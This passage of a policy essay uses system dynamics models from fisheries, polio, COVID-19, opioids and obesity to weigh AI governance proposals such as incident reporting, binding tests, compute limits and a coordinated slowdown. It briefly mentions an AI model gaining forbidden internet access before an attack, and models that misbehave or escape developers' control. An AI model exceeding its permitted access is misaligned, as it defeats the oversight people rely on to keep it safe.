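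The 1992 closure eventually reduced the share of northern cod killed by fishing to less than 5 percent a year. Recovery still took decades, probably in part because the cod had too little capelin to eat. Enforcing limits on fishing can't ensure that the remaining fish multiply.

The models succeeded at diagnosing problems, but their findings protected no fish until someone with authority acted on them. By late 1988, a better statistical method and more data had exposed the overestimate of northern cod. In Gloucester, a simulation helped people find flaws in a plan before they built anything.

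A catch quota protects a fish stock only if it is set low enough. Reported catches of northern cod stayed within the quota every year from 1984 to 1987, but the quota was far too high. An AI law could fail in the same way if it based its testing requirements on developers' own estimates of how dangerous their models are.

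## The record in public health

Public health researchers can often test their simulations against better data than fisheries scientists have, because fish are hard to count, while deaths and cases of paralysis usually appear in official records. But they still have to model how people, governments and donors respond as a disease spreads or retreats.

### Polio and the temptation to stop early

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), whose partners include the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), began in 1988. By 2001, cases of paralysis had fallen from about 350,000 a year to about 2,000, according to Thompson, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues in *Polio Eradicators Use Integrated Analytical Models to Make Better Decisions*. But the program missed its goal of eradicating the virus by 2000, and some of its backers came to doubt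 that northern India could ever stop it. In 2006, critics wrote in the journal *Science* that WHO should not proceed with eradication. According to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, they wanted to fold parts of the program into ordinary immunization once cases fell to 500 or fewer a year.

Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens, who worked with the CDC, used a system dynamics model to compare eradicating polio with controlling it. In *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007), they found that countries had to vaccinate more intensively to eradicate the virus, and that even small cuts could lead to large outbreaks.

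Arithmetic shows why. Their model of northern India assumed that one infected person would infect 16 others if nobody were immune, according to Thompson and Kalkowska's *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* (2020). If 95 percent of people are immune, each infection leads to 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. If 90 percent are immune, each leads to 1.6. After ten rounds, 100 infections become about 11 in the first case and 11,000 in the second. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the first two rounds of the growing outbreak would paralyze about two people, and health workers could easily miss the danger.

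Success makes it tempting to cut vaccination. Suppose a program costs $600 million a year. With 2,000 cases a year, that is $300,000 per remaining case, and with 200 cases it is $3 million. The program then looks ten times as expensive, although it prevents as many cases as before. This creates a loop:

cases → (+) vaccination effort → (−) cases

The loop is balancing, but it works against eradication because effort drops before cases reach zero. In the simulation, once the cost per case passed a threshold, policymakers cut vaccination after a delay. Cases returned, policymakers paid for more vaccination, and the cycle repeated. Over 20 years, this wavering led to more cases and higher total costs than vaccinating intensively until after the virus was gone. The NASA model has a similar loop, in which successful launches lead managers to cut safety work.

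Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens also estimated what it would cost low-income countries to control polio for 20 years without eradicating it. Routine immunization alone would cost more than $3.5 billion and leave about 200,000 people paralyzed every year. Holding cases to about 1,500 a year would cost around $10 billion. Eradication would cost less and leave fewer people paralyzed, even if it went several billion dollars over budget, as long as it was technically achievable.

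### How the polio models influenced policy

In February 2007, two months before the paper appeared, WHO's director general, Margaret Chan, called an urgent meeting of the program's backers. She told them about the new results and said "getting the job done is your best buy". India stepped up vaccination that year and reported its last case of locally spread wild polio in January 2011.

Bruce Aylward credits the model with ending doubts about eradication, but he led the GPEI for many years, and the model's results supported that program. The fullest account of the model's influence comes from the modelers and their partners at the CDC. India might have stepped up vaccination anyway. Thompson and Kalkowska could not find a complete list of the program's decisions, so nobody can count how often it followed or ignored the models.

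The evidence is better for a change in how countries respond to outbreaks. The modelers simulated about 18,000 combinations of responses and policies and found that starting vaccination quickly matters more than reaching as many people as possible in the first round. They presented this to a polio advisory committee in 2005. The next year, health ministers adopted a resolution on responding faster, and laboratories later cut the time to confirm polio from 42 days to 21. If each round of infection takes two weeks and multiplies infections by 1.6, starting a response 21 days sooner means starting when the outbreak is about half as large.

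Policymakers have kept asking for such models. *Review of Poliovirus Transmission and Economic Modeling to Support Global Polio Eradication* (Thompson and Badizadegan, 2024) reports that the number of modeling groups supported by the eradication program's partners had doubled since the earlier review.

### What has happened to eradication since

Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are gone, and the third still circulates continuously only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October 2026, compared with 21 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan officials blame the return of many refugees from Pakistan. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) puts the global total at 48, apparently counting only wild virus.

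Money has also become scarcer. The GPEI (2025) announced a 30 percent budget cut for 2026 and a $1.7 billion funding gap through 2029. Rigby (2025) reported for Reuters that the main cause was a general retreat from foreign aid by the United States and other rich countries, though the shortfall resembles the wavering commitment in the simulation. Donors then pledged $1.9 billion in December 2025, according to Rotary Belux's *Polio vaccination campaign*. Changes in aid budgets explain these events at least as well as the loop does.

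The world has had far fewer cases of wild polio than the 1,500 a year projected in the model under expensive control, so the advice looks good on that measure. It is harder to defend on cost. The model compared control with successful eradication, but almost 20 years later countries are still paying for an unfinished campaign. A later analysis by the same group estimated the program's net benefits at $40 billion to $50 billion, assuming wild polio would be gone by 2012, and the only delay it considered was until 2015.

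Oral polio vaccine created a second problem because it contains weakened live virus, which can spread and regain its strength where too few people are immune. The modelers showed that countries should stop using the vaccine at the same time, since the virus could spread into a country that stopped alone from a neighbor that still used it. In 2016, countries withdrew the part of the vaccine that protects against type 2. Vaccine-derived type 2 virus has since caused outbreaks in many countries.

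The models had partly predicted this. In *An economic analysis of poliovirus risk management policy options for 2013–2052*, Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues (2015) estimated a high probability of at least one outbreak after countries stopped using oral vaccine. An older statistical model, which estimated the risk from past outbreaks, made poor predictions once the program began using different vaccines. The team replaced it with a simulation in which the virus evolves as it spreads.

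### A direct test of a feedback loop

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups sent forecasts of US deaths to a public collection supported by the CDC. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) examined 490,210 of these forecasts to find out what makes a forecast accurate. They came from 61 models and predicted weekly deaths in 57 places, up to 20 weeks ahead. In the short term, models that fitted curves to past data did better than most models that simulated how the virus spreads, but the order reversed beyond four or five weeks.

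These comparisons can't show why a model did well, because the models differed in many ways at once. So Rahmandad and colleagues built a very simple model of their own and ran it with and without this balancing loop:

deaths → (+) perceived risk → (+) precautions → (−) infections → (+) deaths

The model calculates how fast the virus spreads as

β = β(0) × w / (1 + α × f)^γ

Here β(0) is the rate of spread without precautions, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the recent death rate as people perceive it after a delay. The numbers α and γ determine how strongly people respond. The delay can be shorter when deaths are rising than when they are falling, since people may adopt precautions faster than they drop them.

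Suppose that each infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions, that α and γ are both 1, and that f is in daily deaths per million people. Ignoring immunity and the weather, the formula gives these results:

| Perceived daily deaths per million | People each infected person infects | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | grows |
| 1 | 1.5 | grows |
| 2 | 1.0 | holds steady |
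| 5 | 0.5 | shrinks |

Deaths therefore tend toward two per million, but the delay makes them overshoot in both directions, which produces waves. Surprisingly, a forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level did better than many of the models, probably because people's reactions kept pulling the epidemic back toward a steady state.

The researchers fitted their model on 46 different dates, each time using only the data available until the day before, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. With the loop, the model beat the median forecast of the whole group, which is a hard standard because the median leaves out extreme errors. Without the loop, it did much worse than the median and worse than most individual models. With the loop, it also ranked second among all models for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. (Few groups regularly forecast more than 12 weeks ahead, so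 the rankings mean little beyond that.)

This is much better evidence for a feedback loop than a good fit to history, because the model had to predict deaths it had not been fitted to.

The researchers built their model after the events, so hindsight may have helped them choose what to include. Their forecasts also start before the Delta variant changed the course of the pandemic. Because the states' epidemics rose and fell together, a model that got one national peak right by luck would have looked accurate in many states at once.

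*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* finds that some transmission-based models greatly overestimated the spread of the virus, and suggests this happened because people and governments respond when an outbreak worsens. Yet according to *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, only one of the models used to forecast deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change in response.

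Someone could test AI developers the same way, by forecasting their release dates with and without the rivalry loop. But Rahmandad and colleagues warn that a few dozen data points can mislead. They recommend thousands, and a handful of companies can't supply that many releases. The public saw COVID-19 deaths reported every day, whereas AI companies may not disclose the incidents that should worry people, so a loop through public concern is probably weaker and slower for AI.

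### Opioids and policies that backfire

Opioid painkillers can relieve severe pain, but they can also cause addiction and fatal overdoses. In 2017, the US National Academies advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider the wider system when it regulates these drugs. *Applied behavioral and decision sciences* illustrates why with the example of pills made harder to crush or inject. Some people who misused the old pills may switch to more dangerous illegal drugs such as fentanyl.

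Suppose 1,000 people misuse pills and 0.2 percent of them die each year, which is two deaths. A new kind of pill leads 100 of them to switch to illegal drugs that kill 3 percent of users a year. Deaths rise to 900 × 0.002 + 100 × 0.03 = 4.8 a year even though fewer people misuse pills, which is an example of policy resistance. If the new pills also mean that fewer people start misusing opioids, deaths may later fall below two a year, but a regulator who judged the change after one year would see only the harm.

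Researchers can use a simulation to weigh the early harm against the later benefit, provided that its numbers are right. *Prevention of Prescription Opioid Misuse and Projected Overdose Deaths* models three groups: people who misuse prescription opioids without being addicted, people addicted to them, and people who use illegal opioids. The researchers adjusted the model until it matched trends in misuse and deaths from 2002 to 2015, then projected deaths through 2025 and tested what would happen if fewer people began to misuse prescription opioids.

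*Public Health Interventions and Overdose-Related Outcomes Among Persons With Opioid Use Disorder* describes a later national model that divides people by how long they have been in treatment, among other things. The researchers calibrated it to data from 2019 and 2020, then simulated overdose prevention measures for 2021 to 2023. Two years of data can't determine many separate rates, so the results depend heavily on what the researchers assumed or took from other studies. The pandemic also began in 2020 and may have changed drug use and access to treatment.

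Comparing such projections with later deaths is a less direct test than the one for COVID-19. A projection usually assumes that policy and the drug supply stay the same or change in a specified way. If deaths turn out lower, the model may be wrong, or treatment may have expanded. To tell which, researchers would have to rerun the old model with the actual changes in treatment and drug supply, without adjusting anything else, and see whether it gives the right number of deaths.

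### A map of everything

The UK government's Foresight program produced a famous causal loop diagram of obesity for its 2007 report *Tackling Obesities: Future Choices*. Its center is energy balance, the difference between the energy people take in and the energy they use. More than 100 factors surround it in seven groups, according to *Understanding the system dynamics of obesity-related behaviours in 10- to 14-year-old adolescents*. The diagram makes it hard to argue that obesity is only a matter of willpower, and researchers still use it as a model for their own maps.

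Researchers disagree about the value of the obesity map. At a workshop described in *We Need to Talk About Complexity in Health Research*, some participants found it too abstract and simplistic, while others found it useful for communicating. Both views may be right, because the map can persuade a minister that many departments affect obesity without helping the minister decide what to do first. Nobody can run it as a simulation to compare the effect of changing one of its 100 factors with the effect of changing another.

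One response is to look for the best-connected factors. *Quantifying a Systems Map* (McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016) applied network analysis to a diagram of childhood obesity and found that well-known causes were among the most central variables. But the number of arrows that touch a variable is a poor measure of how much it matters. A variable with ten arrows that each pass on 1 percent of a change is more central than one with a single arrow that passes on 50 percent. People who draw a diagram may also give more arrows to the causes they already know well.

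Another response is to ask a narrower question, such as why obesity policy stalls, instead of listing every cause of weight gain. This can produce advice a government can use. *Systems approaches in public health* summarizes a 2024 analysis by Hagenaars and colleagues of the loops that keep governments from acting on obesity. It recommends measures that also benefit other parts of government. For example, a tax on ultra-processed food raises revenue, so a finance ministry has its own reason to keep it.

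### How often researchers check such models

System dynamics has become much more popular in health research since 2013. *A System Dynamics Simulation Applied to Healthcare* (Davahli, Karwowski and Taiar, 2020) found that the most common subjects were patient flow, obesity, demand for health workers, and HIV/AIDS. It also noted that few studies had tried to gather evidence on whether the method is effective.

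Many of the models are hard to check. *System dynamics modeling for cancer prevention and control* cites several earlier reviews. One found that only a fraction of studies that modeled diseases had published their equations. Without the equations, outsiders can't carry out the tests Barlas recommends. Another review, which covered business, the environment and health care, found that researchers had often done little to validate their models.

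The successes are probably also overrepresented, because researchers have more reason to write about a model that a minister used than about one that a minister ignored. Polio is a favorable case because its modelers were studying a disease whose biology scientists understood fairly well, and they had a client with money and more than a decade to revise their work.

### Building models with the people who must act

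In group model building, the people affected by a problem help build the model. *Application of group model building in implementation research* (Estrada-Magbanua, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way to draw out how participants see a problem and what they think might solve it. For *A Community Based Systems Diagram of Obesity Causes* (2015), Allender, Owen and colleagues used the method with 12 people in a rural Australian community who wanted to reduce childhood obesity. The participants first identified what had changed over time, then linked these changes to one another and turned the links into a causal loop diagram.

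Local people know things that researchers don't, and they may be more willing to act on a model they helped to make. Building it together also gives researchers a chance to learn which decisions the participants can take. According to *Decision makers’ experience of participatory dynamic simulation modelling*, policymakers need evidence that compares options, sets priorities and shows which measures are worth their cost. The polio modelers supplied this by giving the expected cost and number of cases for each policy. They built the model themselves but consulted policymakers repeatedly.

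But a group can agree on a diagram that is wrong. If all 12 participants believe that a new sports field will reduce obesity, they will draw an arrow from the field to lower obesity, and drawing it together may make them more confident in it. Their agreement is evidence of a shared view, as is a survey in which they report understanding the problem better. Evidence of better health would be a fall in children's weight compared with children in similar communities that did not take part.

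Researchers have not always distinguished participants' engagement from health outcomes when judging success. Felmingham, Backholer and colleagues (2023), in *Success of community-based system dynamics in prevention interventions*, reviewed research published between 2000 and 2022 because little was known about how such projects define success. If a project is judged by whether people attend and feel involved, it can count as successful without preventing any obesity.

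A stronger study would recruit 40 towns that all want to act, give each the same money and number of meetings, and choose 20 at random to build a model. If obesity fell further in those 20, the modeling would be the likely reason. If the modeling towns also got more money or meetings, any benefit might come from the extra attention. The study would have to run for years, since children's weight changes slowly, and some towns would probably lose interest before it ended.

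Agreement might matter more among AI developers than in a town trying to reduce obesity. In Tan's race model, two companies that trust each other to wait may have no reason to deploy a dangerous system, so a shared belief that everyone will wait could reduce the danger. A workshop might help create that belief, but executives could agree there and still hurry afterward. To find out whether the workshop changed their behavior, researchers would have to measure how much longer their companies tested new models after it than before, and compare that with the change at other developers over the same period.

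## Which interventions would change the system most

A government with little time has to decide whether to start with, for example, a workshop for executives, a faster court or a limit on computing power, each of which would change a different part of the system. System dynamics modelers look for leverage points, places where a small change produces a large and lasting change in behavior. They can search by experience or by calculation, and the two methods sometimes give different answers.

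### Meadows's list

Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, ranked the places where people can intervene in a system. Her first list, in Whole Earth's *Places to intervene in a system* (1997), had nine, and she later expanded it to twelve. The table goes from the weakest to the strongest. The examples about AI developers are not hers.

| Place to intervene | Example |
|---|---|
| Numbers | Raise the fine for skipping a test |
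| Buffers | Keep a reserve of trained testers |
| Physical structure | Build separate, secure computers for dangerous tests |
| Delays | Trace an incident in days instead of months |
| Strength of balancing loops | Hire more inspectors |
| Gain of reinforcing loops | Stop paying bonuses for early launches |
| Information flows | Publish how often developers lose control of models |
| Rules | Forbid the use of a model that has failed a test |
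| Power to change the system's structure | Let an outside body write new tests as models change |
| Goals | Judge a company by its safety record before its growth |
| Outlook behind the goals | Stop seeing AI as a race that somebody must win |
| Ability to question any outlook | Plan for the chance that one's view of AI is wrong |

Numbers come last because people argue about them constantly and they rarely change how a system behaves. Goals rank high because a new goal changes most of what is below it on the list. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, described such a change in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), asking what would happen if people judged AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't had a crash in years.

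Meadows, who trained under Forrester, based the ranking on experience and called what modelers know about leverage points "lore". She thought people usually sense where these points are but push them in the wrong direction, much as managers in the capability trap respond to falling output by cutting time for improvement.

The cases in public health and fisheries give the ranking mixed support. The polio modelers found that starting vaccination sooner mattered more than reaching more people in the first round, which fits Meadows's view that delays matter more than most numbers. Canada, however, already had a rule limiting the cod catch, and boats obeyed it, but the limit was far too high. A number can also matter a great deal if it is close to a threshold. At the infection rate the polio modelers assumed for northern India, the virus spreads if 90 percent of people are immune and dies out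 if 95 percent are.

The list also leaves out how hard each intervention is to carry out. Changing an industry's outlook might achieve more than anything else, but nobody knows how to do it within a year. To test the ranking, researchers could collect a few hundred past policies, have people who don't know the results sort them into the twelve categories, and compare how long the effects lasted in each.

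### Calculating leverage

A modeler can measure leverage by changing one parameter in a simulation, rerunning it and comparing the results. In the two-equation model with a three-year delay, reducing g, the gain of the reinforcing loops, by 10 percent slows the growth of the swings by about a fifth. Reducing the delay by 10 percent slows their growth by about a tenth, and making restraint 10 percent stronger doesn't change it.

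This result holds only near the chosen values, which are invented, so the modeler should also check whether it holds for other values. The middle column shows how often pressure dies down if g is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.1 a year. The last column shows where pressure settles, with g at 0.7, in the version of the model where restraint removes a fraction of the pressure instead of a fixed amount.

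| Change | Pressure dies down (% of g values) | Final pressure in the other version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 0.47 |
| Restraint twice as strong | 23 | 0.23 |
| Delay cut from three years to one | 90 | 0.47 |
| One reinforcing loop removed | 53 | 0.27 |
| Two reinforcing loops removed | 83 | 0.07 |

Weakening the reinforcing loops helps in both versions, while strengthening the restraint helps in only one. Shortening the delay helps greatly in the first version, but in the second it reduces the initial surge and not the final level. Meadows also concluded from experience that it is usually better to slow a reinforcing loop than to strengthen a balancing one.

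However, the table compares changes of very different sizes. Cutting a delay by two years might be far easier or far harder than removing a reinforcing loop, and the model does not account for the difficulty of either.

### Choosing a policy that works in several models

Planners face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on which model is right or how likely each outcome is. Because they can't calculate which policy is best on average, they run each policy through many models with many sets of parameter values, find the conditions under which it fails, and look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of the runs. Fisheries scientists do this in management strategy evaluation.

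Suppose policy A prevents 90 percent of the harm in one model and none in two others, while policy B prevents 50 percent in all three. A planner should choose A only if they can defend being at least 56 percent sure that the first model is right, since 0.56 × 90 is about 50. Otherwise, they have a good reason to choose B.

Planners can also decide in advance how a policy will change. For example, a regulator could require 30 days of testing and extend this to 90 if the rate of serious incidents doubles. Developers would then have a reason to report fewer incidents, so someone other than the developers would have to count them.

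A policy can look robust simply because the planners left out the models in which it fails. The method also favors moderate policies, which is a mistake if the danger requires a drastic one.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Some rules reduce the safety they were meant to increase. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer invests in safety first, the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

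In a simple case of their model, let x be the safety the developer provides and y the safety of the final product. If each company's share of the revenue is worth y, their profits are

developer: y − x²

specialist: y − (y − x)²

Each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 0.5. The final product has a safety of 1.0.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.9. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist must still bring the product up to 0.9. Stopping raises the developer's profit from 0.75 to 0.90, and the product ends up less safe than without the rule. Any requirement between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect.

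| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| none | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but it lets the developer take nearly all the profit. Standards for both companies avoid the backfiring. In the last row, the companies also earn 1.66 together instead of 1.50, so both would gain from regulation if the specialist received a slightly larger share. Without regulation they invest too little, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue that work brings in.

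Laufer and colleagues show that a law can backfire whenever the developer would have invested something in safety anyway and the specialist makes a profit, but they have not shown that any real law has done so. They also assume that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A travel agency can correct a chatbot's mistakes about refunds, but it can't remove the underlying model's ability to help someone build a weapon. And if a developer uses a model only for its own research, no specialist is involved. Both points strengthen the case for regulating developers directly.

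### How the main proposals compare

| Proposal | What it changes | Evidence | Speed | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster incident reporting | Delay between harm and restraint | Polio response; several simulations | Months | Companies define incidents narrowly |
| Binding tests before deployment | Rivalry's effect on testing time | Race models | Years | Tests miss new dangers or internal use |
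| Liability and insurance | Cost of harm to the company | Theory; recent lawsuits | Months to years | Harm is too large or hard to trace |
| Limits on computing power | Capital and AI research loops | Theory; few data | Years | Developers need less computing power |
| Fewer developers, or a cautious public one | Rivalry loop | A race model | Years | Power concentrates, or the race gets more crowded |
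| Commitments conditional on rivals | Direction of the rivalry loop | Race models; one small experiment | Weeks to months | Secret cheating; antitrust law |
| Protection for employees who speak out | Loss of dissent; delay in warnings | Testimony | About a year | Managers ignore the warning |
| Independent, changing evaluations | Link between scores and safety | Audits of benchmarks | Months | Companies restrict access or results |

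Faster reporting would probably have made a difference at Hugging Face. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access about six weeks before the attack. If OpenAI had been required to tell an outside body within three days, someone might have asked whether it had fixed the cause. But the team would first have had to recognize that the access was a reportable incident. Developers will also resist such a requirement, because a candid report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could make promptly filed reports inadmissible, but that would weaken liability.

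Legal protection for employees might not have helped with that warning, which seems to have been lost rather than suppressed. It would do more for people who have already complained internally without result. If it also persuades worried employees to stay, it slows the loop in which each departure makes the next more likely. Companies will object that protected disclosures could expose trade secrets. That concern is fair if employees can go to the press, but weak if they go to a regulator.

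Outside evaluators need to see more than a finished model. In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving a team of them the same kind of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could check training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Government supervisors sometimes work among bank staff in a similar way. But evaluators who sit beside developers for years may come to think like them, and METR's experience with redactions shows that access doesn't guarantee publication. Rotating the teams and regularly replacing the tests would help with the first problem, though not the second.

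Binding tests take the decision about testing away from executives who are afraid of falling behind. If every developer must test for 60 days, none can cut that to 30 because a rival has released a model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals differ on what happens when a model fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator can't block a deployment under OpenAI's plan, but the government can block or reverse one under Anthropic's, as it can with aircraft. In Meadows's terms, OpenAI is proposing a new information flow, while Anthropic is proposing a new rule.

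The weakness of both plans is that they are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. The companies might move faster themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Hassabis, who wanted something like the body that oversees American stockbrokers. But if developers pay for the body and set the passing score for its tests, they can also lower that score.

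Insurance could make developers pay for the risk of an accident before one happens. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. A fair premium would be $100 million a year. If better testing halved the risk, the premium would fall to $50 million a year. But insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, and nobody has such a record for AI disasters. They also couldn't pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions.

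Limits on computing power act directly on the capital loop, and inspectors can verify chip counts more easily than developers' intentions. But if the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves each year, a fixed limit allows developers the equivalent of eight times as much after three years. A government would have to keep lowering the limit while developers still owed money for capacity they could no longer use, so they would resist strongly. The limits would also achieve less if AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and economists can't yet tell from their data whether they can.

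Reducing the number of developers helps in the race model where firms share a fixed pool of resources. A merger that combines two companies' budgets may leave the merged company with less to fear from rivals, but it also lets that company build faster. A cautious public developer might lead others to slow down, which can happen in the same model when one firm credibly commits to going slowly. However, it would also add a competitor, and officials might later tell it to win the race.

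### Could rivals slow down together?

The calls for restraint in September 2026 included a three-step plan from Amodei: outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between those countries and authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

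No company wants to be the only one that slows down, which Connor Martin describes as a kind of prisoner's dilemma in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. AI stocks fell in the days after AI leaders called for restraint, and OpenAI postponed its stock market listing. The effect on investors may have been brief, since Anthropic had a record listing two months later.

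Whether a pact can hold depends partly on how quickly cheating comes to light. Suppose a company that secretly breaks the pact gains $10 million a month until its rivals find out. They then start racing again, and the cheater loses $5 million a month compared with keeping the pact. If it looks two years ahead, cheating pays only if it can stay hidden for more than eight months:

10 × 8 = 5 × (24 − 8)

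If the company looks only one year ahead, perhaps because it expects the race to be over by then, cheating becomes worthwhile after four months. Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the end of the race seems to get closer. If a secret head start would give the cheater a permanent lead, it may have nothing to lose later, so inspectors would have to catch it before the lead grew large.

Cheating that involves a large training run is easier to spot because the run needs a great deal of hardware and electricity, whereas a thousand AI agents looking for better training methods may look like ordinary office work. A limit on the pace of progress would be harder still to enforce. Even with unusual access, METR could estimate only that Anthropic's pace was between 1.5 and 2.8 times the old one, so a company accused of exceeding a limit of 1.5 times could plausibly deny it. The employees who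 signed *Pacing the Frontier* recognized the problem and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools.

American antitrust law is the other obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output. Safety may not be a defense, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

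Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk, but also little benefit, in letting each company decide for itself whether to stop. A formal agreement carries much more risk. Notifying rivals, verifying that they have stopped and punishing those that haven't would make the pause work, but also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend but would still carry legal risk.

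Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter developers from less ambitious cooperation, such as testing models together or sharing information. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, replies that existing law leaves developers more room to cooperate than this debate suggests.

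Within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that the other leaders accepted it in their replies. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The suit may fail, but it gives executives a reason to say less in public, which makes it harder for the companies to trust each other.

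The US government has shown little interest in an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but the administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to explain what the law allows. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

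Felstead notes that a law requiring every developer to stop at a specified danger threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Companies would also no longer have to rely on their rivals' promises, although someone would still have to check compliance. But Congress would have to pass such a law, and President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

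Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the easiest international agreement to reach, shared tests before release harder, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself harder still. He compares such a limit to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A limit on AI would be harder to verify, though, because satellites could help count missile silos but can't see what software is running in a data center. China first reacted by calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

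Developers can slow down without a formal agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry in August, when the companies had none, to racing drivers under a yellow flag. In a real race, officials wave the flag and penalize anyone who overtakes, but the AI industry has no such officials.

### The case against slowing down

A slowdown delays AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year slowdown delays treatments that would save a million lives a year. Counting only lives, the slowdown is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by more than 0.1 percentage points. If that chance is 10 percent and an extra year of safety work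 would remove a tenth of it, the slowdown is clearly worthwhile. It isn't if the chance is one in ten thousand, since even removing all of the risk would save only 100,000 lives on average. Much of the disagreement is about these probabilities, which a simulation of the industry cannot determine.

A slowdown does less harm if companies slow only the development of stronger models, because doctors and researchers can keep using the existing ones. It does more harm if the economy depends on the AI boom. Martin cites a projection that AI investment may account for as much as 2.5 percent of US output next year.

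Critics also fear that a slowdown would entrench the companies that organize it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. If four companies may lawfully agree on how fast to improve their products, they can charge more for older ones, and newcomers may face tests designed around the leaders' methods. A government that decides who may train powerful AI also gains a great deal of power. Uncontrolled competition could concentrate power too, because one company's lead may compound until it is far ahead. A slowdown should therefore come with published criteria, an expiration date and a right of appeal.

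A slowdown can also backfire if it binds only the careful developers. Anthropic has warned that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. And if companies keep buying chips while they pause training, the first training run after the pause can be much larger than the last one before it. A company that increased its computing capacity by 5 percent a month would have about a third more after six months. Some of the progress delayed by the pause would then happen faster once training resumed.

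### Which proposals depend on one disputed assumption

Faster detection of trouble seems to help in models that otherwise have little in common. It helps in every version of the two-equation model, lets health workers stop polio outbreaks while they are small, and reduces the gain from cheating on a pact. Independent evaluations also seem useful. In EleutherAI's model, halving the monitoring effort does a lot of damage, and the audits of Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench found real faults, a result that doesn't depend on assumptions about how strong the rivalry is. Neither proposal requires a view on whether catastrophe is likely, which should make them easier to agree on.

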